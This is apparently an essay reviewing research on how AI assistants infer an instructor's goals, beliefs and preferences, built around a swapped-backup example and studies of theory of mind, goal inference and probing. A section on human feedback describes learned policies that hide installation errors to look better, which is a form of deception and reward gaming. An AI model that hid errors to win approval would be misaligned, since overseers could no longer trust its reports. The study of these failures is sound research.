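Suppose an instructor keeps an old backup in folder A and the current one in folder B. A colleague swaps the backups, so A now holds the current one. The instructor then tells her assistant, "Delete folder A." The assistant knows about the swap. Before reading her message, it assigns a probability of 0.95 that she wants the old backup deleted and 0.05 that she wants the current one deleted. It also knows that people accidentally name the wrong folder two per cent of the time.

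Thin goal inference multiplies each prior by the probability of the words. It assumes that she knows where the backups are, so if she wanted the old one gone, she would name folder A only by a slip. The weights are

old backup: 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019

current backup: 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049

Dividing each by their sum gives a probability of 72 per cent that she wants the current backup deleted.

Now add one variable, whether she has heard about the swap, and suppose there is a 0.6 chance that she hasn't. In that case she thinks the old backup is still in A, and will name A 98 per cent of the time if she wants it gone. The weights become

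old backup: 0.95 × (0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02) ≈ 0.566

current backup: 0.05 × (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98) ≈ 0.020

The old backup now gets about 97 per cent. This doesn't depend on her being so likely to have missed the news. If q is the chance that she hasn't heard, the two readings are equally probable when

0.95 × (0.02 + 0.96q) = 0.05 × (0.98 − 0.96q)

which gives q ≈ 0.031. A chance of ignorance above about three per cent is enough to reverse the thin reading. This case is more sensitive to what the instructor knows than the table for eight was, because the thin reading attributes a very unusual goal to her, and even a small chance of ignorance explains her words better.

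### Allowing for more mistakes

A defender of thin inference could repair the calculation without mentioning beliefs. If people name the wrong folder at a general rate e, the weights are 0.95e and 0.05(1 − e), and the old backup becomes the more probable target once e is above five per cent. It is reasonable to expect more wrong names after a swap, and a system could learn the rate from records of similar cases. An error rate of 59.6 per cent gives exactly the same answer as the belief variable did, because informed and uninformed people together would name the wrong folder that often.

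This repair fails when the instructor knows about the swap, perhaps because she replied to the colleague's message about it. A system with a belief variable can then set the probability that she is unaware of the swap to zero, and "Delete folder A" again means the current backup with a probability of 72 per cent. A system with a general error rate between five and 95 per cent infers that she wants the old backup deleted whichever folder she names. The table shows how often each method would get the goal wrong if it always chose the more probable reading.

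| What the system assumes | Wrong for people who know of the swap | Wrong for people who don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone knows** | 2% | 98% |
| **Nobody knows** | 98% | 2% |
| **A general error rate of 5–95%** | 5% | 5% |
| **A 0.6 chance of ignorance for everyone** | 5% | 5% |
| **The truth about each person** | 2% | 2% |

The belief variable therefore does no better than the cruder repair until the system has some evidence about who knows. Being wrongly certain that the instructor is ignorant harms the system's performance as much as being wrongly certain that she knows.

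The table also treats all mistakes as equally bad, although accidentally losing the current backup is much worse than losing the old one. If losing the current backup is more than about 2.6 times as bad, even an assistant that accepts the thin reading should spare it, and a sensible assistant would ask before deleting either. The example shows that ignoring beliefs can lead a system to the wrong goal, but the system could still avoid the worst outcome by considering the stakes.

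Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) study a similar problem in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. In one of their examples, a simulated agent takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe, and that one walk isn't enough to tell whether it was avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop or heading for a noodle shop that it didn't know was closed. Their program infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. It finds that a strong liking for noodles fits the route well if the agent believed the noodle shop was open, but that the route gives no evidence about whether it likes noodles if it knew the shop was closed.

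They also warn against treating systematic mistakes as random noise, as a general error rate does. For example, a model may correctly predict that a man will smoke every day and still fail to infer that he wishes he could quit.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

The folder calculation assumed a lot about the instructor, including that she nearly always names the folder she believes is right. Without such assumptions, a system can learn little about goals from behaviour.

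Economists and computer scientists both try to infer what people want from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the two fields, describes a difficulty they share, which is that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A reward function expresses a goal numerically by scoring each action in each situation. Some of this ambiguity is mild. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even unlimited data on an expert's choices cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by "shaping". Shaping is like adding a bonus for entering a situation and taking it back on leaving. It changes the scores, but it doesn't change which behaviour is best as long as the environment stays the same.

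Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more serious result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's rationality, biases and false beliefs. Its output is the person's policy π, so p(R) = π. An observer who knows π tries to infer p and R.

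The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is one line long, because we can always choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the goal is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer can predict everything she does, which strictly includes her answers to questions about what she wants.

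Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate ways to split a policy that fit the behaviour perfectly but reveal nothing useful about the person. Here is how they apply to the instructor with the two backups.

| Reward function | Planner | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Produces her actual behaviour whatever the goal | She wants nothing, and would have typed "Delete folder A" anyway |
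| One for whatever she does, zero for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | All she wanted was to type those words |
| Minus one for whatever she does, zero for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | She wanted not to type them, and acted against her own wishes |

Every sensible explanation of the instructor's behaviour also has a negated version that fits equally well. If she wants the old backup gone and pursues this fairly competently, she would behave the same way if she wanted to keep it and acted against that goal just as reliably. Nothing she does can distinguish the two explanations, but an assistant that accepted the second would work against everything she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, which implies that whatever an assistant does, there is some goal for which its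 loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the many theories that fit their data. An observer could do the same and reject the idea of a perfectly self-defeating instructor as too contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann test this approach by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

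Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour contain enough information to reproduce it, because running the planner on the reward function generates the behaviour. A few short steps then turn the behaviour into a degenerate explanation, for example by giving a reward of one to whatever the policy does. A degenerate explanation can therefore be only slightly longer than the simplest explanation of the behaviour. Converting a sensible explanation to its negated version adds only two minus signs, one to the planner and one to the reward function.

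Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long. The proof covers only languages in which the basic steps are short. Even a slight difference in length can matter. If a simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit, ten extra bits make an explanation about a thousand times less probable. A simplicity prior might therefore pick out the sensible explanation if that happened to be the shortest.

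Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct account of a person's goals and biases isn't the simplest one that fits their behaviour. It would have to include the size of every human bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as rational, which people from different cultures disagree about. The negated twin, which reverses the person's goal and assumes they pursue it as badly as possible, is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because a program that picks the lowest score doesn't have to be longer than one that picks the highest.

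They conclude that a system needs assumptions it can't derive from observation, about what people are likely to want or how they go about getting it. They call these normative assumptions. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. In the folder example, the assumptions were the prior of 0.95 and the rule that people name the folder they have in mind 98 per cent of the time. A system might learn both figures from past requests, but only if someone had already interpreted those requests.

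The theorem doesn't favour modelling the instructor's beliefs over thin inference, which also assumes a planner, namely one that always works from true beliefs.

### False beliefs about what happens next

With suitable assumptions, a system can sometimes recover a person's goal without knowing what she falsely believes. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows this for people who compare short clips of a robot's behaviour. In its example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows the robot taking a short path to the left edge of a grid, and the other shows it taking a longer path towards the treasure. She prefers the first because she wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. If the system assumes that she knows the grid, it will infer that she wants the robot at the left edge.

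Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip as

Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

where r is the reward for each action aₜ in each state sₜ, and V is how promising she thinks the robot's final position s_T is. The system fits both to her choices. Her false belief about the grid then shows up as a high V at the left edge, and r contains only what she wants.

Any r and V that fit all the instructor's choices provably give the right goal if two axioms hold. The first is that some reward function expresses her preferences over complete futures. The second is that she judges a clip by imagining how it would continue, in a world where early events have no permanent effect on how often each situation occurs. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the axioms are assumptions about how she forms her preferences.

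The result wouldn't protect the backup. The person with the grid sees where the robot is and is wrong only about what it can do next, whereas the instructor is wrong about what is in the folder now. Deleting a backup also has permanent effects. The proof uses her preferences between every possible pair of clips, whereas the assistant has only one sentence as evidence.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

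Instructors can also be mistaken when they judge the result. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs or actions. If they see everything that happened, and choose the better outcome more reliably when the difference is larger, their choices determine how much they value each outcome up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best behaviour.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, ask what happens when people see only part of it. They assume that a person who sees an observation o values it at

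V(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s)

where s is something that might have happened, B(s | o) is how probable she thinks it is, and G(s) is how much she would value it. A system that ignores the difference between what she sees and what happened learns V, which measures how good things look to her, and treats it as G.

They prove that if each outcome always looks the same to her, a policy that is best for V but not for G must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, compared with a policy that is best for G but not for V. Deceptive inflation means that she overestimates the policy's results by more and the results look better to her. Overjustification means that she underestimates the policy's results by less, but the results are worse.

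Each fault comes with an example in which an assistant installs software and the person sees only a log. In the first, the assistant can suppress error messages, so when the log doesn't mention a program, the person can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. If she is too trusting, her feedback rewards hiding errors. In the second, a successful installation doesn't appear in the log unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which the person would rather not read. If she is too suspicious when the log doesn't mention a program, her feedback rewards turning on detailed logging anyway. With simulated evaluators, the system switched between behaviours almost exactly where the theory predicted.

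### When a model of beliefs restores the goal

A system that knows what the evaluator believes can try to infer G from V. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with a real case in which people watched a simulated robot hand on video. They sometimes rewarded the hand because they thought it had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. If the system had known what they believed, it could have attributed the reward to grasping the ball.

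Suppose the assistant deletes one of the two folders, and the instructor sees only the message "Folder deleted". She is 97 per cent sure that it was the old backup. If doing nothing is worth 0 to her, losing the old backup is worth 1, and losing the current one is worth −10, she values the message at

0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × (−10) = 0.67

and gives the same feedback whichever folder has gone. Even if the assistant knows the figure of 97 per cent, it learns only that 0.97x + 0.03y = 0.67, where x is the value of losing the old backup and y the value of losing the current one. The true values satisfy this equation, but so do x = 0.4 and y = 9.4, which would make deleting the current backup the best thing to do.

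Now suppose the assistant sometimes also reports the size of the deleted folder, and that this leaves her thinking either folder is equally likely to be the one deleted. She values that message at −4.5, so the assistant also learns that 0.5x + 0.5y = −4.5. Only the true values, 1 and −10, satisfy both equations. This works even if her beliefs are inaccurate, as long as they differ between messages and the assistant knows what they are.

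Lang and colleagues' general result is that feedback determines the value of every outcome, up to a constant, only if no other set of possible values would produce the same feedback. Lang and Forré extend this result to people who think in terms of features, such as whether the ball is in the hand, rather than complete sequences of events.

Lang and colleagues also tried the method on simulated evaluators in four cases where ordinary training had failed. Taking the evaluators' beliefs into account led to the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the system kept hiding errors because the feedback was too ambiguous. They also describe a case where some goals consistent with the feedback would lead to worse behaviour than ignoring beliefs.

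They also prove that when the feedback determines the goal, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred goal. If the assistant thinks the instructor is 95 per cent sure after the first message, when she is actually 97 per cent sure, it infers values of about 1.2 and −10.2, which is harmless. But how small the error has to be depends on how much her beliefs differ between messages. If the second message had left her 96 per cent sure instead of evenly split, the same error would give values of about 0.1 and 11.1, and the assistant would conclude that she wants the current backup gone.

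Since nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, Lang and Forré suggest using a broader model that can represent every combination of values and feedback the true model allows. If the feedback identifies the goal under the broader model, it identifies the true goal. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but haven't tested this.

These results support a limited instructor model, since B covers only what the evaluator believes about the outcome.

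### The cost of a wrong model of the instructor

A more detailed model of the instructor can also be wrong in more ways. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare two assumptions a robot could make about someone showing it what to do. The robot could assume that the person is literal and just does the task, or that she is pedagogic and chooses her actions to teach the robot, much as the speaker in the Rational Speech Acts model chooses words for a literal listener.

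In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and knows that the pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts out undecided and sees a person take the pavement, its conclusion depends on which kind of person it assumes she is. If it assumes she is literal, it believes with a probability of two thirds that grass is forbidden. If it assumes she is teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is unjustified if she was in fact literal. Mistaking a teacher for a literal person only leaves the robot less sure than it could be.

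Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and the pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ the robots that assume each, and U the payoff they share. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first and last steps hold because each robot does as well as possible with the kind of person it expects. The middle step holds because a teacher does at least as well with the literal robot as someone who isn't trying to teach does. So wrongly assuming a teacher is never better than wrongly assuming a literal person, and is usually worse.

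They then tested the robots on data from 60 people moving through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which cost points. Some participants knew that a learner would see what they did and that the learner's score would earn them a bonus. Even with these participants, the literal robot was slightly better at inferring which colours were dangerous, though the difference was not statistically significant. Only 70 per cent of them fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations, that much variation cut the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90 per cent, which would still have put it ahead of the literal robot, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

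A better model of the participants did not help either. A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted their movements much better than either did alone, but the robot that used it inferred their goals no more accurately. Milli and Dragan show that a better predictor can even be worse at inferring goals. It may be more accurate when the goal is already clear but less accurate when the goal is ambiguous.

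The theorem is about teaching and doesn't cover false beliefs. A literal person may still be wrong about where her backups are, so the theorem is no reason to ignore that possibility. It does count against trusting an elaborate model of the instructor just because the model predicts what she will do.

### What is proved and what is assumed

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no method can infer people's goals from their behaviour without assuming something about how they pursue those goals. Their theorem doesn't establish how much a system must assume, so a few assumptions or a full model of the person's mind could meet the requirement. Simplicity can't be relied on to tell a goal from its opposite, but the stronger claim that it favours absurd explanations remains a conjecture.

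The proof that a model of the evaluator's beliefs can recover the goal assumes that the system already knows what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues also assume that people choose by a fixed formula. They acknowledge that this is false in practice, but regard it as an optimistic assumption. Nobody has yet shown outside simulations that a system can learn people's beliefs accurately enough for the method to work.

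The case for including a belief variable in the folder example requires much weaker assumptions: that people usually name the folder they think is the right one, that few people want to delete a current backup, and that there is more than a three per cent chance the instructor missed the news of the swap. All three are plausible in an ordinary office. If they hold, a system that assumes everyone knows about the swap will usually misread the instruction.

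## How often the right reading depends on what the instructor believes

A false belief reversed the meaning of "Delete folder A", but most folders are where their owners think they are. Tracking an instructor's beliefs helps an assistant only when the instructor is mistaken in a way that changes what the assistant should do. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens in ordinary work. Psychologists and computer scientists have instead set up situations in which a belief might matter and recorded whether people or programs take it into account.

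A program may get better at following unclear instructions because it tracks what the instructor believes, stores her preferences, or sees more of the situation. Researchers often credit theory of mind for such improvements, but only an improvement that comes from tracking the instructor's beliefs is evidence for a limited instructor model over thin goal inference.

### Adults who overlook what the speaker knows

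In the director task, a participant moves objects around a grid as instructed by a "director", who sits on the other side and can't see all of them. In *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003), participants themselves hid an object in an opaque bag. Suppose the bag held a roll of tape, and both people could see a cassette tape. When the director said to move "the tape", she could only have meant the cassette. Participants knew that she didn't know what was in the bag, but they often took her to mean the roll, and some tried to move the bag. Keysar and colleagues concluded that even adults do not reliably use theory of mind to interpret what others do.

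*Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric* reports several attempts to make the director's perspective harder to overlook. Participants swapped roles with her during practice, and in one version she had a false belief about what was in the bag. Neither change helped, and participants made about as many errors when she was mistaken as when she was merely ignorant. The right answer is also the same in both versions, because the director isn't asking for the roll of tape whether she thinks the bag holds a ball or has no idea what it holds. A system could get these trials right by recording which objects she has encountered, in Butterfill and Apperly's sense, without representing her false belief.

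People seem to have more trouble using the director's perspective than working it out. In *Error rate on the director's task*, Legg, Olivier and colleagues (2017) found that participants made no more errors when they had to judge how an object looked to the director than when they only had to judge whether she could see it. *Perspective-taking across cultures*, a comparison of Taiwanese and British adults, likewise describes adults as easily calculating what a partner can see but often failing to use this to interpret her words. In *Why are there limits on theory of mind use*, adults made fewer errors when they followed an arbitrary rule than when they interpreted instructions from the speaker's perspective. But *Reduced egocentric bias when perspective-taking compared with working from rules* reports the opposite.

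If participants can succeed by following a rule, the task may not measure theory of mind. Rubio-Fernández (2016) argues in *The director task* that a participant can perform perfectly by ignoring every object the director can't see, which takes selective attention but no thought about the director's mind. Researchers in an earlier study found that people did about as well when a picture of a camera replaced the picture of a director, and concluded that adults rarely think about mental states in such tasks. Rubio-Fernández disagrees, because a drawn director has no more of a mind than a camera does. She also suspects that the task puts heavy demands on attention, much as Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) argued about the false-belief tests that young children fail.

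Rubio-Fernández's own experiment used 21 pairs of students at two computers. The follower saw four pictures, one on a grey background, and had learned that the grey square was empty on the director's screen. In seven of the 32 trials, Rubio-Fernández secretly let the director see that picture too. The director might then see an orange fish and a blue fish, and ask for "the orange fish". A follower who thought the director could see only one fish had a reason to wonder why she mentioned the colour. This was a weak clue, since people often mention colours unnecessarily, but 16 of the 21 followers said afterwards that they had suspected the director could see the hidden picture, and all 16 gave examples. One other follower thought the director was just being helpful. The remaining four had noticed nothing odd, and reported that they had tried to ignore the grey square.

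All the followers clicked on the right pictures. The usual measures would rate the four who ignored the grey square as excellent perspective-takers, although they had probably thought least about the director. The other followers show that people keep track of a speaker's knowledge and revise their view of it when her words don't fit. An assistant could pass the ordinary director task with a rule such as "consider only files the director can access", but it would need a model of her knowledge to notice, as those followers did, that she knew more than it had assumed.

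*Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* explains the errors differently. The director in Keysar's experiments was a confederate with a script. The researchers repeated the task with scripted and unscripted speakers, and argue that the scripted instructions were uncooperative because they gave less information than a listener could expect. A speaker who knows that some objects are hidden from her can guess that one of them might be another tape, so she says "the cassette tape". Listeners who rely on her to do this have some reason to consider the roll of tape when she says only "the tape". In a 1977 study, two real participants talked freely to coordinate an arrangement of drawings, and adults made virtually no errors.

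If this explanation is right, speakers prevent many of the misunderstandings that the experiments create, and fewer everyday instructions depend on tracking what the speaker can see. But a speaker can add the extra word only if she knows she is missing something. An instructor who hasn't heard that her folders have changed places has no reason to word her request more carefully.

### Requests from someone who missed a swap

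An experiment with infants, reported in 2010 by Victoria Southgate, Coralie Chevallier and Gergely Csibra, closely resembles the case of the swapped folders. An adult put two unfamiliar objects into two boxes while a 17-month-old watched, and a second person then swapped the objects. The first adult pointed at one box, said there was a "sefo" in it, and asked the infant to get the sefo. Infants tended to go to the box she pointed at if she had seen the swap. If she had been away, they tended to go to the other box, which now held the object she had in mind.

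Her words, her gesture and the positions of the objects were the same in both cases, so a listener who considered only those facts would have brought the same object each time and been wrong in one case. The infants needn't have represented her belief as such, because tracking where she last saw each object would have been enough. But they would have needed some record of what she had missed.

A year earlier, David Buttelmann, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello had published a similar experiment about helping. A man put a toy in one of two boxes, and someone moved it to the other while he was out. He came back and tried to open the empty box, which he couldn't unlock. Most 18-month-olds helped by opening the box that now held the toy. When he had instead watched the toy being moved and still tried the empty box, the children tended to help him open that one, as if they thought he wanted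 something other than the toy.

Beate Priewasser, Josef Perner and colleagues argued in 2018 that children could do this without attributing a belief. On their teleological account, a child who gathers from the whole scene that the man has come back for his toy only has to know where the toy is to help him. If he stays in the room, watches someone move the toy and then goes to the other box, the child has less reason to think he wants it. They added a third box so that the two accounts predicted different kinds of help, and reported that the children's choices fitted the teleological account better.

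Neither infant result has replicated reliably. In 2018 Cristina Crivello and Diane Poulin-Dubois repeated the helping experiment with 18-month-olds and did not find the original pattern. Replications of the request experiment have had mixed results. These findings and the failed replication by Kampis and colleagues make it doubtful that infants reliably use beliefs to interpret requests. The request experiment is useful to a designer even if infants can't pass it, because it isolates an instruction that nobody can interpret correctly without knowing what the speaker has missed.

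### Assistants that see what the instructor sees

Research on AI assistants has mostly tested vague instructions, not mistaken ones. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built an assistant called CLIPS to help a human in a maze of keys, doors and gems. An earlier model had only watched a human and a robot in the same maze. The human might walk towards a door and say "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. CLIPS estimates how probable each goal is, much as the earlier model did, then chooses the action with the least expected effort across those goals. If the human could still be after either of two gems, it may unlock the one door that leads to both.

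CLIPS uses only the human's actions and words as evidence of her goal, while still accounting for how its own actions have changed the maze. If it had stood still so far and treated this as part of her plan, it would infer that she wants a gem she can reach without help, and it would keep standing still.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems and 25 problems in a simulated household, and compared it with versions that used only part of the evidence. The table shows the average probability that each version gave to the true goal.

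| Evidence | Maze | Household |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions and words** | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| **Words only** | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| **Actions only** | 0.31 | 0.25 |

A hundred people who judged the maze problems averaged 0.67. The full version of CLIPS also chose the right keys and doors far more often than assistants that took instructions literally. All of this improvement came from context. Both partners see the whole maze, and CLIPS has no variable for what the human believes about it.

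In one problem, the human asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS brings both. She may have overlooked the second door, or she may have known about it and not mentioned the second key. CLIPS can't determine which, but she needs both keys either way. For many incomplete instructions, the most helpful action is probably the same whether or not the instructor is mistaken.

Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) adapted the same mazes for language models in *Theory of Mind in Action*. Their Instruction Inference task has 20 scenarios, eight with clear instructions, six with incomplete ones and six with ambiguous ones. Their agent, Tomcat, is a language model that must work out which gem the instructor wants, reply to her and list the steps. They tested three models in this role, with two prompts. The basic prompt explained the game and walked through two problems. The other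 gave seven worked examples with the reasoning spelled out, and added some rules, including one to apply theory of mind. They also gave 52 students ten scenarios each, with essentially the same information as the basic prompt. The table shows how often the models and the students identified the instructor's goal.

| | Basic prompt | Worked examples and added rules |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 50% | 85% |
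| **DeepSeek-R1** | 60% | 80% |
| **Gemma-3-27B** | 5% | 30% |
| **Students** | 80% | Not tested |

The best versions, which Saad and colleagues describe as comparable to people, had seven worked examples, while the students had only two. When the models had roughly the same information as the students, they did worse. The samples are also small. GPT-4o improved by seven scenarios, which is statistically significant, but DeepSeek-R1's improvement of four is not.

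The improvement came from more context, in the form of examples and rules. The experiment can't show whether the rule about theory of mind contributed anything, because the prompts differed in several ways at once. It also didn't test false beliefs. Saad and colleagues classified unclear instructions by which of Grice's rules of conversation they break. They excluded instructions containing false information because they thought these were less typical of cooperation. But someone who asks for the wrong folder after a swap they don't know about is trying to cooperate, and so was the programmer who asked DWIM to delete backups that didn't exist.

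Tomcat also had to judge whether each instruction was clear. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o appears from its scores to have called all 20 unclear. Even with the worked examples, it misjudged five of the eight clear ones. An assistant that asked a question whenever it judged an instruction unclear would have interrupted people far too often.

### A coding agent that remembers its user

The largest improvement comes from a system that models the person in more detail. In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) pair a coding agent with a second agent that models the user's goals, preferences and intentions. They call this modelling "theory of mind". After each session, the second agent records what the user wanted, what they preferred and how they seemed to feel, and combines these records into a profile that the coding agent can consult in later sessions. If a user says "implement a web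 scraper", for example, the profile may show which software library they prefer.

They tested the system on two benchmarks of 500 programming problems each, with deliberately vague instructions. Another language model played the user and could answer questions. In one benchmark, each simulated user also had one of 15 profiles based on real developers, and the agent had access to earlier sessions with that user. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding agent, the system solved 59.7 per cent of these problems, and 18.1 per cent without the second agent. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4 and 13.5 per cent.) In the other benchmark, which has no user histories, the figures were 63.4 and 51.9 per cent.

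The gain was much larger where histories were available, which suggests that it came mainly from stored preferences. The tests check whether the code works, not whether it suits the user's taste, so the preferences probably helped by affecting how much the agent could find out. Some simulated users disliked long exchanges, answered only one question, and might refuse to answer if the agent asked too many at once. An agent that knew this could use its one question to ask for the information it most needed.

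A coding agent that searched the old sessions itself did worse than one with a partner on every model tested, so access to the history was not enough. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, searching reduced the share of problems solved from 18.7 to 14.4 per cent. In a preliminary trial on 100 problems, a single agent that did both the coding and the user modelling solved 27 per cent. The gain therefore depended partly on summarising the history and on having a separate agent do it. The smaller gain in the other benchmark can't come from supplied histories, and may reflect the second agent's reading of the current conversation.

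None of this tests false beliefs either. The simulated users had the full description of each problem, along with hints, so they were vague but not mistaken. The agent could get what it needed by asking. Zhou and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark without histories, also found that interaction helps agents with underspecified tasks. A good answer supplies the missing fact whether or not the agent models what the user believes.

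Zhou and colleagues also gave the system to 17 professional developers for three weeks. The developers accepted 74 per cent of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12 per cent with changes. Typical suggestions were to add tests for a new function or to keep edits small, which again are preferences. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the developers got more done with the system.

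The simulated users also rated the agent's work, and the rate at which it failed a task but still got a high rating rose from 8.8 to 21.5 per cent with the second agent. Zhou and colleagues read 44 of these cases and concluded that the users had not been misled but were rewarding careful investigation and clear communication. Even so, a model of the user raised approval when the agent failed the task, as people who expect training to favour such models would predict.

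### When a belief changes the answer

A designer can check whether an instruction calls for belief tracking by asking what the assistant should do if the instructor has the facts right, and what it should do if she has them wrong. If the two answers are the same, knowing what she believes can't improve the action, though it may improve the explanation. The table applies this test to the examples so far.

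| Situation | Example | Does her belief change the right action? |
|---|---|---|
| She and the assistant see the same things | Three red keys in a maze | No, her actions show which one she wants |
| She asks for too little | One key requested, two needed | No, she needs two in any case |
| She leaves out a preference | Which software library to use | No, past sessions or a question can supply it |
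| A hidden object fits her words better | The cassette and the roll of tape | Yes, but a record of what she can see is enough |
| Something changed while she was away | The swapped folders or the "sefo" | Yes, it reverses the answer |
| Her plan rests on a false assumption | File permissions that won't keep Tom out | Yes, she needs a correction |

Some programs already decide case by case whether to model a person's beliefs. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write a small model of a person for each new situation. If the person can see everything relevant, their beliefs will match the facts, so the program can leave beliefs out. It has to include beliefs for a student who is looking for lunch and can't see all the food trucks on campus. The system answers questions about people and doesn't follow their instructions,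 but an assistant could decide when to track beliefs in the same way.

The cases in the lower rows of the table will be more common in some kinds of work than in others. Suppose five per cent of instructions come from someone who has missed a relevant change, and this alters the right action in a fifth of those cases. Tracking the instructor's beliefs would then matter for one instruction in a hundred. If 30 in a hundred are vague in some other way, a developer would improve more answers by giving the assistant better context or a memory for preferences. Misreading that one instruction could still do the most harm, if it leads the assistant to delete the only current backup.

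That share may also grow as assistants do more work on their own. If an assistant spends an afternoon reorganising a user's files, she is likely to miss some of the changes, and her next instruction may refer to folders as they were that morning. The assistant has better evidence about her beliefs than a colleague would, because it has records of what it moved and what it told her. It can use these to work out what she has missed, without drawing on her habits, her mood or anything else about her.

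## Whether today's language models represent the person who is asking

A language model processes everything an instructor writes, so it may pick up her age, income or mood whether or not the task requires them. For example, if she writes that she can't face more questions from Martin, a researcher could look inside the model for signs of her stress.

A probe may be able to decode a user's stress from a language model's activations. As with any probe, a researcher would still have to alter the activations to find out whether the model uses the information. The probe might also succeed only because the activations retain the words that give the stress away, so its success wouldn't show that the model represents the stress, in the sense of having inferred it from what the user wrote.

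### What a probe can read

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, level of education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. They used conversations in which language models played users with assigned traits. The probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time when applied after a prompt that asked the chatbot about the user. Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that the chatbot builds an internal model of its user.

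Viegas (2024), one of the team, questioned this in a talk. When a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe predicts that the user is wealthy. But it may be detecting the association between the word "Rolls-Royce" and wealth in text, rather than the chatbot's representation of the user.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much can be inferred about the person asking from the words alone. Garg trained simple classifiers on the same conversations, using only counts of single words, word pairs and short runs of letters, with no access to a language model. The table compares the classifiers' accuracy with that of the two kinds of probe Chen and colleagues trained.

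| Trait | Always guessing the commonest value | Wording alone | Probe after a question about the user | Probe at the end of the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Age** | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| **Gender** | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| **Education** | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| **Socioeconomic status** | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

The differences between the wording classifiers and the better set of probes are within the margin of error. The other probes, which Chen and colleagues used to steer the chatbot, all did slightly worse than the wording classifiers.

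Garg also found that the users' messages alone revealed as much as the whole conversations, so the clues were in what the role-playing models had written. Some of these clues had little to do with the traits. When he trained the classifiers on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations by Llama-2-Chat, their accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 per cent, because they had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes when it plays, for example, a teenager.

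### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg's general point is that a probe score means little until we know what a simpler method would have scored. He therefore compares each score with two reference points:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Here T is the quantity to be predicted, such as a user's age. O is some limited information, such as counts of words, and I is everything the model received. Var(T) measures how much age varies among users, and E[Var(T | O)] is the average variation that remains once we know the word counts. The floor is therefore the share of the variation that the word counts explain, and the ceiling is the share that the full conversation could explain. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe with a score of R² recovers

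(R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

of it. Suppose the full conversations could explain 80 per cent of the variation in age. If word counts already explain 60 per cent, a probe that scores 0.6 recovers none of the headroom. If they explain only ten per cent, the same score recovers 71 per cent of it.

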